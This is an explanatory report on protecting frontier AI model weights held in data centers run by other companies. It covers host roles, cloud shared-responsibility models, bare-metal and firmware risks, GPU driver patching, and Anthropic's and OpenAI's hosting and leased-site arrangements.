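# Security of frontier AI models on computing infrastructure run by other companies

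## Who owns and runs the machines that frontier AI uses

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time. Their developers, such as Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (ChatGPT), train them on large clusters of specialized chips and need more chips to answer users' requests. Most of those chips are in buildings that other companies own, and other companies' staff often keep them running. Ordinary businesses have long kept payrolls and customer records on rented servers, but the risks are greater for frontier AI because most of what a developer spends on a model goes into producing one set of files, and because several of the companies that rent out the servers build competing models.

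### What a thief would take

Those files hold the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output, so the finished weights are the product of the data, chip time and research that went into them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a finished model costs far less, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only the weights, some chips and the model's architecture, the structure its designers fixed before training. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

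A developer cannot revoke stolen model weights as it can a stolen password. The thief's copy works without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot monitor its use, cut off a dangerous user, or take the copy back. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

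Frontier model weights take up terabytes, which makes it easier to spot or block someone copying them over a network. But a commercial model has to be online around the clock, so its developer cannot keep the weights in isolated storage. Every data center that serves the model needs a working copy, so the number of places to guard grows with the number of sites.

### Landlord, chip owner, operator, developer

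The machines that frontier AI uses involve four main roles. The landlord owns or manages the building, its power and its cooling. The chip owner has bought the servers inside. The operator's staff run those servers from day to day. The developer trains the model and wants to keep its weights secret. One company may fill several roles. Here, "host" means any outside company whose premises or machines hold a developer's weights.

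The split matters because each role gives a different kind of access to the machines. A landlord's technicians can physically reach the racks, while an operator's engineers can wipe and reinstall a server remotely and may never enter the building. They do this over a management network, which *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes as separate from the network that links the chips to one another and the one that leads to storage and the internet. The operator also uses the management network to monitor temperatures, fans and power draw.

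Developers obtain their computing in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the building | Who owns the chips | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler cloud | The hyperscaler, or a landlord it rents from | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler |
| Neocloud | The neocloud, or a landlord it rents from | The neocloud | The neocloud runs the hardware; the developer often controls the software on it |
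| Colocation | A landlord with several customers | The developer, or a company that leases chips to it | The developer, with the landlord's technicians as "remote hands" |
| Purpose-built leased site | A company that builds for one developer | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

Hyperscalers are the very large general cloud companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. In October 2024 Patel and Nishball counted four large neoclouds (CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius) and a couple of dozen smaller ones with little experience of running data centers. Neoclouds often rent out bare metal, meaning whole physical servers with no layer of the provider's software between the customer and the machine.

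Real contracts mix these roles. A hyperscaler can also be a tenant. Patel and Nishball reported that Microsoft, which has its own construction teams, was spending about $200 million a month on chips at neoclouds. Stargate, OpenAI's largest building program, splits the roles among several companies. Oracle provides the hardware and software, the Japanese investor SoftBank arranges the finance, the builder Crusoe also participates, and OpenAI uses the result, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

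The clearest recent example of a purpose-built leased site is in Pike County, Ohio, on land that includes a former uranium enrichment plant. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced in *OpenAI joins PORTS-Pike project* that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The site will hold only Nvidia computing equipment. The announcement does not name the owner of the chips or the company whose staff will administer the servers, which are the two facts that matter most for the safety of the weights.

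### Why developers rent

Building at this scale takes more capital than lenders will readily give a young company. OpenAI once planned to finance its own sites, but lenders were wary of a firm that was burning cash without a proven long-term business model, and it shelved the plans, DIGITIMES reports. In July 2025 it instead agreed with Oracle to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity (one gigawatt is roughly the power demand of a million homes). The two companies share construction risks and cost overruns, and OpenAI keeps a say in the design. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target of $600 billion for computing, and a presentation in July raised it to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

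Renting also lets developers pay later. In Ohio, OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available. A long contract also reserves chips, power and floor space years ahead without obliging the developer to build and run every site. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* stresses this advantage in its account of Anthropic's agreement with the neocloud Nscale.

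When demand exceeds these plans, developers buy whatever computing is available. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic received $5.0 billion worth of computing under short-term commitments, at a price well above that of its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the company's share-sale filings. A company that pays that much more to get computing quickly is probably not in a strong position to insist on stricter security terms, though the filings do not establish this.

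### Who hosts Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's position is better documented because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. The October 26, 2026 version commits it to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Its three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Between May and October, Anthropic also signed deals with SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. An amended filing a week after the October 26 version put commitments of every kind at about $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that could still lapse, either because a party may terminate or because the supplier has yet to secure money, buildings or permits.

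OpenAI has published no comparable document. In its March 31 announcement of a funding round, OpenAI (2026) listed its cloud providers as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services (AWS), CoreWeave and Google Cloud. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler estimated that the Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon contracts total about $688 billion, most with terms of five to eight years, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, on the Chinese news site DoNews. The newest host is the neocloud TensorWave, which will supply 457 megawatts of AMD chips at several American sites, starting in the first half of 2027. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports that no other customer will share that capacity.

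The table below draws its information on Anthropic's individual suppliers from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) and, for Microsoft, from the draft prospectus as summarized in *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026). An empty cell means no contract appears in these sources.

| Host | Kind of company | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hyperscaler and rival developer | At least $121.3 billion | Cloud provider, no sum given | Cape Fear Advisors; OpenAI |
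| Amazon | Hyperscaler | At least $110.0 billion | About $138 billion | Cape Fear Advisors; 杨 |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | About $31 billion | About $250 billion | Parekh; 杨 |
| Oracle | Hyperscaler | | About $300 billion | 杨 |
| SpaceX | Owner of a rival developer | Up to $120.5 billion | | Forlini |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | Contract, no sum in filings | Up to $22.4 billion | Cape Fear Advisors; 杨 |
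| Nscale | Neocloud | $45 billion | | Channel Insider |
| Akamai | Internet services company | About $11.6 billion | | Cape Fear Advisors |
| TensorWave | Neocloud | | 457 megawatts, no sum given | Dina |
| SB Energy | Builder and owner of a leased site | | About 8 gigawatts, no sum given | OpenAI |

These figures are promises to pay over many years, and much of the capacity does not exist yet, so they do not show which sites hold weights today. The public record is also an incomplete list of hosts. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed in 2026 and found eighteen relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Akamai's filings name Anthropic, for example, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. The CoreWeave contract appears only in CoreWeave's press releases and a presentation to investors, not in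 either company's filings. Outsiders who want to judge how well Anthropic's weights are protected therefore cannot be sure they know every company to ask about.

Google, by contrast, develops the Gemini models and runs them in its own data centers. In November 2026 it announced another, a $17 billion data center in Wyoming (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). SpaceX owns both xAI and the chips xAI uses. In such a company, the developer, the chip owner and the operator answer to the same management, which can screen the staff, set the rules for the management network and decide who else may use the building. The company still faces threats from hackers and its own employees, but it does not need another company's cooperation to guard against them. Anthropic is moving slightly in this direction with Anthropic Direct, under which it leases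 dedicated capacity, although outside partners will still manage the buildings.

### Hosts that are also rivals, investors and customers

Anthropic's prospectus describes its ties to Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "multifaceted and complex". All three compete with it in AI, have invested in it, and buy its models. Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first, and that they may learn things about its business and computing requirements that help them compete. A host can gather this kind of commercial information by watching how much power and how many chips a customer uses. Reading the customer's model weights would be much more serious and would take deliberate effort, but the host starts from the same position inside the data center.

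However, Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to protect Claude's weights, since a leak from an Amazon data center would damage one of Amazon's largest assets. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Amazon values the stake at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon. The stake does not give Amazon a say in how Anthropic protects itself, at least not through votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's strategic business partners mainly hold nonvoting stock.

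OpenAI's ties to other companies are just as extensive. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank were the main investors in its March funding round, and Microsoft invested again. Nvidia is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy, the future owner of the Ohio site, and will reportedly pay up to $105 billion to cover a shortfall if SB Energy has to sell the campus, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. SpaceX is a harder case because it competes directly with Anthropic and would mainly stand to lose a customer, though a very large one, from a leak at its own site.

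These incentives make a host's management less likely to steal, but they do little to deter a bribed technician or a foreign intelligence service, because neither cares about the host's share price.

### Attackers and the RAND scale

To compare defenses, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, with the help of interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, national security and the security industry. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer reaches a level when it can probably stop the corresponding class of attacker from stealing its weights:

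- SL1: amateurs with little time or money.
- SL2: professional hackers who look for easy opportunities.
- SL3: organized cybercrime groups, and insiders who abuse their access.
- SL4: the ordinary operations of the world's leading state hacking organizations.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those states.

RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, so a capable criminal group may well come close to a weak state. The scale measures the security achieved, which is important for hosted models. RAND addressed its recommendations to AI companies, but a thief can take the weights from whichever copy is easiest to reach, so a developer with excellent security in its own offices and a careless host is only as secure as the host.

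Outside hackers, the most familiar threat, can be at any level of the scale. When a developer rents servers, hackers have a second company to break into. They can steal the developer's credentials, or break into the host and reach the servers through the management network.

Other tenants are customers of the same host who share equipment or a network with the developer. They have the advantage of starting inside the host's perimeter with a legitimate account. An exclusive contract like TensorWave's with OpenAI keeps other tenants off the dedicated machines, but it doesn't limit the operator's own access.

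The host's staff include technicians with access badges, engineers with administrative passwords and the contractors who work beside them. RAND's SL3 security level is meant to protect against insiders. That term most readily suggests the developer's own employees, whom the developer can interview, monitor and dismiss. The developer has no such power over the staff of a landlord or a neocloud, so it must rely on the host to vet them or on technology that keeps them away from the weights.

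The host's executives are hard to place on the scale. They need no hacking skill, because they can order staff to grant access, change the security rules or hand over equipment. They also have the most to lose if they are exposed. The risk is greatest where the host is a competitor, or where a government can give it orders.

States can work through any of these people. An intelligence service can break into the host from outside, rent servers under a false name, recruit a technician, or, where the law allows, compel the company's leadership to cooperate in secret. A developer aiming for SL4 or SL5 therefore has to assume that some of its host's staff may be working for the attacker.

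## How security duties are divided between cloud provider and developer

Protecting a model's weights from any of these attackers takes work by at least two companies. Cloud providers publish a shared-responsibility model, which states which security tasks the provider performs and which it leaves to the customer. A developer that spends billions with one provider can negotiate its own terms, but the negotiation starts from the published division of tasks.

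### What the providers publish

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* separates security "of" the cloud, which is Amazon's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. Amazon secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines, which each behave like a separate server. A customer that rents a virtual machine secures its operating system, its own programs and its firewall settings. The division depends on the service. If the customer only stores files with Amazon, Amazon also runs the operating system, and the customer manages the data, encryption options and permissions.

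AWS calls patching, the installation of fixes for security flaws, a shared control. AWS patches its infrastructure and customers patch their own operating systems and applications, but "shared" doesn't mean that either side checks the other's patching.

On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the customer keeps responsibility for its data, connected devices, accounts and access rules, whatever service it rents. Microsoft has added a note on AI, under which it secures the infrastructure and the hosting of models, while customers protect sensitive data and guard against malicious prompts. The note suits companies that use a model on Azure, but a developer that stores its own weights there is also responsible for protecting them, because they count as customer data under Microsoft's general scheme.

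Google Cloud divides duties in a similar way but is unusually frank about the weaknesses of this approach. It says that the two sides' duties in handling a security incident "aren't easily defined", and that customers may struggle to work out who should deal with a new vulnerability. It also says that most cloud breaches come from misconfiguration. In response, Google offers "shared fate", which includes ready-made secure configurations, firmer advice and cyber-insurance through Munich Re and Allianz. This should reduce customers' mistakes, but insurance cannot recover copied weights, and shared fate adds to the existing division of duties rather than replacing it.

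The neocloud CoreWeave divides security duties into eight layers. It handles the lower four (physical, network, compute and platform), and the customer handles the upper four (data, access, application and the customer's own legal and privacy duties). The compute layer includes the operating system, the hardware drivers and endpoint detection, which is software that watches each machine for signs of intrusion. On this service, CoreWeave therefore controls more of the machine than Amazon does when it rents out a virtual machine.

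### From the building up to the weights

The table below combines the providers' documents with the requirements of two demanding buyers. NVIDIA (2026) sets out what NVIDIA requires of clouds that use its chips and rent computing back to it. SF Compute's *Cluster Requirements* lists the requirements for a marketplace that sells time on other companies' clusters. In a "managed cloud", the provider runs the operating system and cluster software, and the developer brings its model and code. Individual contracts can assign any of these tasks differently.

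| Layer | Managed cloud | Virtual machines | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Server hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider, sometimes with the developer's inspection or help |
| Management network | Provider | Provider | Provider, sometimes with limited access for the developer |
| Data network | Provider runs it, developer sets traffic rules | Provider runs it, developer sets traffic rules | Provider runs it, developer may control how it is partitioned |
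| Virtualization | Provider | Provider | None, unless the developer adds its own |
| Operating system and GPU driver | Provider | Developer inside the virtual machine, provider outside it | Developer, if it installs its own system |
| Cluster scheduler | Provider | Developer, unless it buys a managed one | Developer, unless it buys a managed one |
| Storage | Provider runs it, developer sets permissions | Provider runs it, developer sets permissions | Provider for shared storage, developer for disks in its servers |
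| Identities and keys | Provider runs the system, developer decides who gets access | Same | Developer for its own machines, provider for its own staff |
| Weights | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The developer can do very little in the bottom layers of the stack. The provider guards the building, keeps the power on, and buys, repairs and replaces the servers. For example, when CoreWeave's monitoring finds a faulty machine, CoreWeave replaces the hardware without waiting for the customer to ask.

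Firmware is the software built into components such as the main board, the network card and the GPU (the type of AI chip that NVIDIA sells). Some of it starts before the operating system, so malicious firmware can undermine all the software that runs above it and can survive a complete reinstallation of the server. CoreWeave's layer-by-layer table has no row for firmware or the management network. Both presumably belong to the server hardware, which CoreWeave manages, but the table doesn't show how quickly CoreWeave updates them. As a buyer, NVIDIA explicitly requires its providers to return all firmware to a known good state between customers, and every piece of firmware must carry a cryptographic signature that the machine checks as it starts.

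The management network connects to a small computer on each server's main board, the baseboard management controller (BMC). An administrator can use the BMC to reconfigure the server or install firmware even when the server is off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's researchers found in BMC firmware from working data centers, and nine functioning exploits they built. An intruder who controls these devices can keep hidden access to a whole fleet of servers. NVIDIA therefore requires its providers to isolate the management network from every network that customers can reach, and to admit their own administrators only through a hardened gateway server.

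At higher layers, access to data depends on who controls the software. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, controls their memory and can ordinarily read it. An operating system administrator can open the files and programs on that machine. The cluster scheduler, usually Kubernetes or Slurm, assigns jobs to machines, so whoever controls it can start a program on a server that holds weights. In its managed service, CoreWeave runs the Kubernetes control software and automatically reverses any changes customers make to the managed parts.

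Providers also run the shared storage, while the customer decides who may use the data in it. Customers can regain some control over the storage by holding the encryption keys. CoreWeave planned to release a feature called Remote Key Encryption to a limited set of customers in the last quarter of 2026. It leaves the key in a vault that the customer runs, so the customer can cut off access on its own. This protects stored files, but it doesn't protect weights once a server has decrypted and loaded them, which it must do before a GPU can use them.

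All the providers leave the customer responsible for its data, including model weights, so the weights row is the same in every column. In a managed cloud, however, the customer controls almost none of the layers through which a thief could reach that data.

### What bare metal changes

Bare metal is the usual answer to this problem. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that frontier labs take bare-metal clusters, insist on "zero-trust" policies (under which no person or machine gets access merely for being on the right network) and generally give the neocloud's operators read-only access. The article names no labs on this point, but Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt interview neoclouds and their customers as part of their work.

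Renting whole servers removes the provider's hypervisor and keeps other customers off the same machine. If the developer also installs its own operating system, the provider's engineers start without an administrator account on it. SF Compute, one such buyer, accepts no hypervisor or control panel from the supplier, installs its own operating system and drivers, and takes administrative control over the partitioning of the fast network between the GPUs. It also requires access to the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), partly to confirm that each server has secure settings and current firmware. In return, it gives the supplier notice before making lasting changes to those settings and asks for approval before installing firmware, so the two companies share control of the firmware.

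A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, but the cloud provider may still administer its operating system. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* notes that CoreWeave uses bare-metal machines for both its control software and customers' work. On its standard service, CoreWeave also supplies the operating system and drivers. At another neocloud, Nanos and colleagues learned that a single key held by the provider gave full administrator access to every server in their cluster. A developer therefore has to ask who holds such keys as well as whether the servers are virtual.

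Read-only access needs the same scrutiny. It helps prevent sabotage by stopping an operator from altering a machine, but an operator can steal weights without altering anything. The restriction protects the weights well if the operator can see only temperatures and error counts, but hardly at all if the operator can see disks or memory.

The provider's staff have physical access to the servers and run the management network, whatever the developer installs. On a well-run bare-metal cluster, only people with physical or management access can reach the weights, and they are the hardest people for the developer to monitor.

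Bare metal also creates its own risk, because the previous customer had full control of the server too. NVIDIA's BlueField network cards contain a separate computer with its own processor, memory and operating system. In the default mode, Nanos and colleagues explain, the server's administrator can install new software on the card. On a rented server, that administrator is the customer. Wiping the server does not wipe the card, so a hostile customer could leave altered software on it for the next customer. The provider can prevent this by switching the cards to a stricter mode and reinstalling their software between customers. The danger is greatest with capacity that a developer takes over at short notice, as Anthropic has been doing, and much smaller with new machines that a provider has reserved for the developer from the start.

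### How a flaw in GPU software gets fixed

On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced 114 vulnerabilities in its GPU software. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 were in the GPU driver, the program that lets an operating system use the chip, and that these extended to firmware and to code in the operating system's core. The other 16 were in vGPU, software that lets several virtual machines share a chip. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that the most severe flaw, rated 9.9 out of 10, was in the vGPU manager for Linux. The vGPU manager runs on the provider's side of a virtual machine.

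Some providers can learn of such flaws early. NVIDIA tells members of its embargo program about vulnerabilities before publication so that they can prepare fixes, and Nanos and colleagues urge neoclouds to join. Everyone else, including attackers, finds out on the day of the announcement. This head start may be shrinking. Security teams told the same researchers that when an AI model finds a flaw, other people using that model have probably found it too.

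Who installs the fix depends on the type of service, shown in the table's columns. In a managed cloud, the provider installs it and the customer has to wait. With virtual machines, both may have to install updates for the same flaw. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists three components affected by a flaw that NVIDIA disclosed in May: the ordinary Linux driver, the driver inside virtual machines and the vGPU manager outside them. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that an attacker could use the flaw to run code, gain higher privileges or steal data, and that its severity score was 8.8. Part of the system stays vulnerable until the customer has updated its driver and the provider has updated the manager. On bare metal where the developer runs its own operating system, the developer has to update the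 driver on every server itself.

CoreWeave's managed service falls between these cases. CoreWeave prepares the driver update, but by default a minor update stays pending until the customer acts, and it takes effect on existing servers only after a restart. On NVIDIA's rack-sized systems, the customer must also arrange maintenance for the entire rack, because all the linked servers must run matching drivers. Under Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Crusoe similarly supplies corrected system images, and customers apply them by replacing the running machines. A developer in the middle of a long training run has good reason to delay the update. If it does, its servers keep running the vulnerable driver even though the provider has done its part.

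A developer without access to a server's BMC has to rely on the provider to update the firmware on its GPU boards. According to Mondoo, a security company, CVE-2025-23337 allows someone with administrator rights on the BMC to take over the separate controller on the GPU board in NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. A similar flaw in the older Hopper generation required a firmware update, according to an alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council. The provider's own administrators already have the access an attacker would need to exploit CVE-2025-23337.

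A developer can easily check which driver version is installed, but checking anything below the driver is hard. The command nvidia-smi displays the driver version. The developer needs the exact release, and the list that AWS publishes for its SageMaker inference service gives only the major version for each type of machine. From inside a virtual machine, the developer cannot directly inspect the provider's vGPU manager. To check firmware, the developer needs either BMC access, which SF Compute insists on, or a reporting system like the one NVIDIA requires, where it can look up the firmware version on each server. Both methods rely on the machine's report about itself, so tampered firmware could return the expected version number.

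### Where tasks fall between the parties

Some gaps come from the customer's own choices. Crusoe warns that a customer that replaces or heavily changes the add-on that manages GPU drivers becomes responsible for it. A developer might do this to gain control and then overlook the need to patch it.

Other gaps involve the hardware's suppliers. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company running GPUs in Dell servers for a financial customer asked whether it had to install the May fix on machines with no outside connection. Dell's support staff had referred the company to NVIDIA, but it had no NVIDIA support license. These were not rented cloud servers, but a neocloud that buys from Dell could have the same problem, and its customers would be one step further removed from the suppliers.

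Patching schedules add to the delay. Only a few of the neoclouds that Nanos and colleagues tested tracked security bulletins automatically, while most relied on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. NVIDIA tries to prevent this by contract, requiring its providers to fix critical flaws within agreed deadlines, name a person accountable for each fix, and get NVIDIA's signature before leaving a flaw open. But NVIDIA also expects to be able to postpone ordinary maintenance by at least two weeks, which shows that even a careful customer's desire for uninterrupted computing can conflict with fast patching.

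Customers may learn little about a breach afterwards, as a case in South Korea shows. On December 6, 2026, NHN Cloud, which runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, disclosed that an attacker had broken in through a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver. The attacker reached a container (a lightweight package for running software), and malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors, according to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*. Some customers' virtual servers had contacted outside addresses. TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* reports that the first attempt came on November 29 and that NHN Cloud had found no leak of personal data. NHN Cloud did not name the flaw or the driver version, so outsiders cannot tell whether someone had failed to install an existing fix, or whether installing it was the provider's job or a customer's.

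### What a division of tasks cannot do

A provider can accept a task in its shared-responsibility model and then do it badly or not at all. Buyers with enough leverage run their own checks. SF Compute tests every cluster before accepting it and records the firmware versions on each server, rather than relying on suppliers' assurances alone. NVIDIA has an automated test suite for its requirements, but many of the operational ones, such as rules on who may do what to a running system, have no clear test. For requirements without one, NVIDIA relies on the provider's own grading, followed by a review.

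The published shared responsibility models also don't treat the provider as a possible attacker. AWS, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave each list what the provider will protect and what the customer must protect, but none includes protecting the customer from the provider as a separate task. The provider supervises its own staff, which gives little reassurance to a developer whose provider is also a competitor.

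NVIDIA goes further than the published models for dividing security duties. It requires two authorized people to take part in any high-risk action on the provider's production systems, with a time-limited exception for emergencies. Software must enforce the rule, and logs must record both names. This would hinder a single bribed technician but would do much less against executives, who can order both people to take part.

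## Colocation and purpose-built leased sites

A developer that doesn't want a cloud company administering its servers can buy or lease the servers itself and put them in someone else's building. It can then take over the server hardware, firmware and management network, which a cloud provider would control even under a bare-metal contract. The landlord still controls the building and who can enter it.

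### An ordinary colocation hall

In an ordinary colocation building, banks, websites and telephone companies may rent space in the same room. Visitors pass the landlord's guards at a shared entrance, show a badge or identification, and usually go through a mantrap, a pair of doors that never open at the same time. Each tenant keeps its racks in a steel-mesh cage or in locked cabinets. The landlord's cameras cover the corridors, and a tenant can often add its own cameras and locks at the cage.

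The cage is mainly meant to keep out other tenants' staff, who have a legitimate reason to be a few meters away. It gives less protection from the landlord, which can normally enter to deal with fires, leaks and electrical faults. The landlord's technicians also enter when the tenant asks them to replace a failed disk or move a cable, a service called "remote hands".

The landlord manages power and cooling for every tenant through a building-control system, a network of sensors, valves and switches. An intruder in that system cannot use it to read model weights, but could overheat the hall or cut its power. Either would interrupt the model's service and bring repair crews into the cage.

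The lease sets out what the landlord and tenant may each do. One data center lease on Law Insider, a database of contracts, has separate clauses on access control, campus security, the landlord's essential services and the system that controls electrical load. Outsiders may not be able to read such terms in full, as Applied Digital redacted parts of its August 2025 lease of a building to CoreWeave when it filed the document. A developer that rents CoreWeave's servers in that building also depends on this lease, though it isn't a party to it.

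Anthropic uses colocation too. Its job advertisement for a *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)* covers both "owned sites and colocation partners" and calls for an understanding of how being a tenant changes security controls and incident response.

### A site with one tenant

At a single-tenant site, one developer's machines fill the building or the whole campus. Guards can turn away anyone who has no business with that developer, and the developer can put its security requirements into the design before construction starts. Anthropic has created a post for this. According to its *Data Center Physical Security Lead*, the holder is responsible for the physical security of all "Anthropic-spec" data centers.

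The table below compares common practice in colocation halls with the arrangements that Anthropic and its partners describe in their job advertisements. Individual contracts can differ.

| | Ordinary colocation hall | Single-tenant site |
|---|---|---|
| Hires the guards | Landlord | Operating partner or developer, often through a guard company |
| Controls doors and cameras | Landlord, though the tenant may add its own at the cage | Developer or operating partner, depending on the site |
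| Runs power, cooling and building controls | Landlord, for all tenants together | Landlord or operating partner, for one tenant |
| Enters for repairs | Tenant's staff, landlord's technicians, equipment makers | Operating partner's technicians, repair contractors, developer's staff |
| Enters in an emergency | Landlord's staff, emergency services | Operating partner's staff, guards, emergency services |

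Control of the access system matters more than who employs the guards, because whoever administers the system can add people to the list of those allowed in and may be able to alter the record of who entered. Anthropic intends to do this administration itself in Australia. Its job listing *Country Lead, Data Center Security* (2026), posted in July, puts an employee in charge of the access, video, alarm and visitor systems, working alongside site operators and contract guards.

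The division is less clear in the United States. Fluidstack, a neocloud that builds sites for Anthropic, has sought its own engineer to design access controls, cameras, biometric checks, mantraps and sensors that detect tampering with racks. Fluidstack's *Senior Data Center Physical Security Engineer* (2026) does not mention Anthropic, so it does not show which company will manage door access at Anthropic's sites.

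### Anthropic's leased sites

On November 12, 2025, Anthropic announced its first large project of this kind, a $50 billion plan to build data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York. More sites were to follow, with the first opening during 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called it the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly rather than through a cloud company. Anthropic said the sites would be custom-built for its work and create about 800 permanent jobs. It said it chose Fluidstack for the company's speed and did not mention security.

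Fluidstack does not necessarily own the buildings it uses. In August 2025 it signed three ten-year colocation leases with TeraWulf, a company that develops and owns data center campuses, for more than 360 megawatts at Lake Mariner in western New York. The leases are worth about $6.7 billion, according to *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements, Including Data Campus Expansion* (2025), an announcement from Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley. Lockwood, in online notes on Fluidstack's projects, lists the locations of Anthropic's custom sites as undisclosed and suggests that they could overlap with TeraWulf's campuses or be new. If they do overlap, TeraWulf would be the landlord at sites that Fluidstack operates for Anthropic.

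Anthropic deals directly with TeraWulf in Kentucky. TeraWulf (2026) announced on July 6 that Anthropic had signed a 20-year lease, worth about $19 billion, on a campus in Hawesville. The campus will supply about 401 megawatts to the computing equipment, with the first capacity due in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, according to w.media's *Anthropic signs 20-year lease for AI data center campus developed by TeraWulf* (2026).

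On August 10, Anthropic announced Theseus Infrastructure with the Australian asset manager Macquarie and GIC, which invests Singapore's foreign reserves. Theseus will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic, initially in the United States. Funds that Macquarie manages will own it together with GIC and supply most of the equity for each project, according to Macquarie (2026). The partners gave no budget, sites or timetable (The Next Web, *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*).

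The Next Web describes the Theseus sites as dedicated to Anthropic alone. Macquarie calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", which means the main tenant and does not by itself rule out others. For security, Anthropic would need exclusivity written into each lease.

GIC's stake will probably raise questions about a foreign government's influence. Holding shares in the company that owns a building does not give an investor's staff access to the server rooms, but the investor can help choose the managers and the operating company. Owners can also change during a long lease, so an AI developer needs some say over who may buy its landlord. Macquarie, for example, completed the sale of another data center business, Aligned, three weeks before announcing Theseus.

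Anthropic's October prospectus calls its leased sites Anthropic Direct. Around September 30, 2026, the company began signing purchase commitments and leases for the program, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Forlini reports that Anthropic's partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers.

The five-year term suggests that much of this rent is for chips. Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip designer Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and facility agreements run for 20, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The newsletter quotes the prospectus as describing a strategy of securing data center capacity early and deferring larger spending on chips. The first Anthropic Direct site opened this year, and the prospectus names a Fluidstack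 company as providing development and operations services.

Press reports have sometimes called these Anthropic's "own" data centers. In June, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic planned to lease and manage its own sites and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements. Under the arrangement described in the prospectus, Anthropic chooses the sites and leases the chips but owns neither, and its partners manage the buildings day to day.

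### Who works on the machines

Anthropic's job advertisements give the most detailed public picture of how it divides the work with outside companies. Its advertisement for a head of crisis and incident management describes its campuses as "run day to day through operating partners, site vendors, and contracted security services". According to its advertisement for a *Data Center Facility Operations Lead*, outside companies install and maintain the electrical and cooling equipment.

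Site partners and specialist vendors carry out repairs to the servers. Anthropic's *Repairs Program Lead* sets standards, trains the site partners and oversees the return of failed parts to their makers or to repair depots. Disks keep their contents when unplugged, so Anthropic needs to encrypt, erase or destroy any that held weights before they leave the site.

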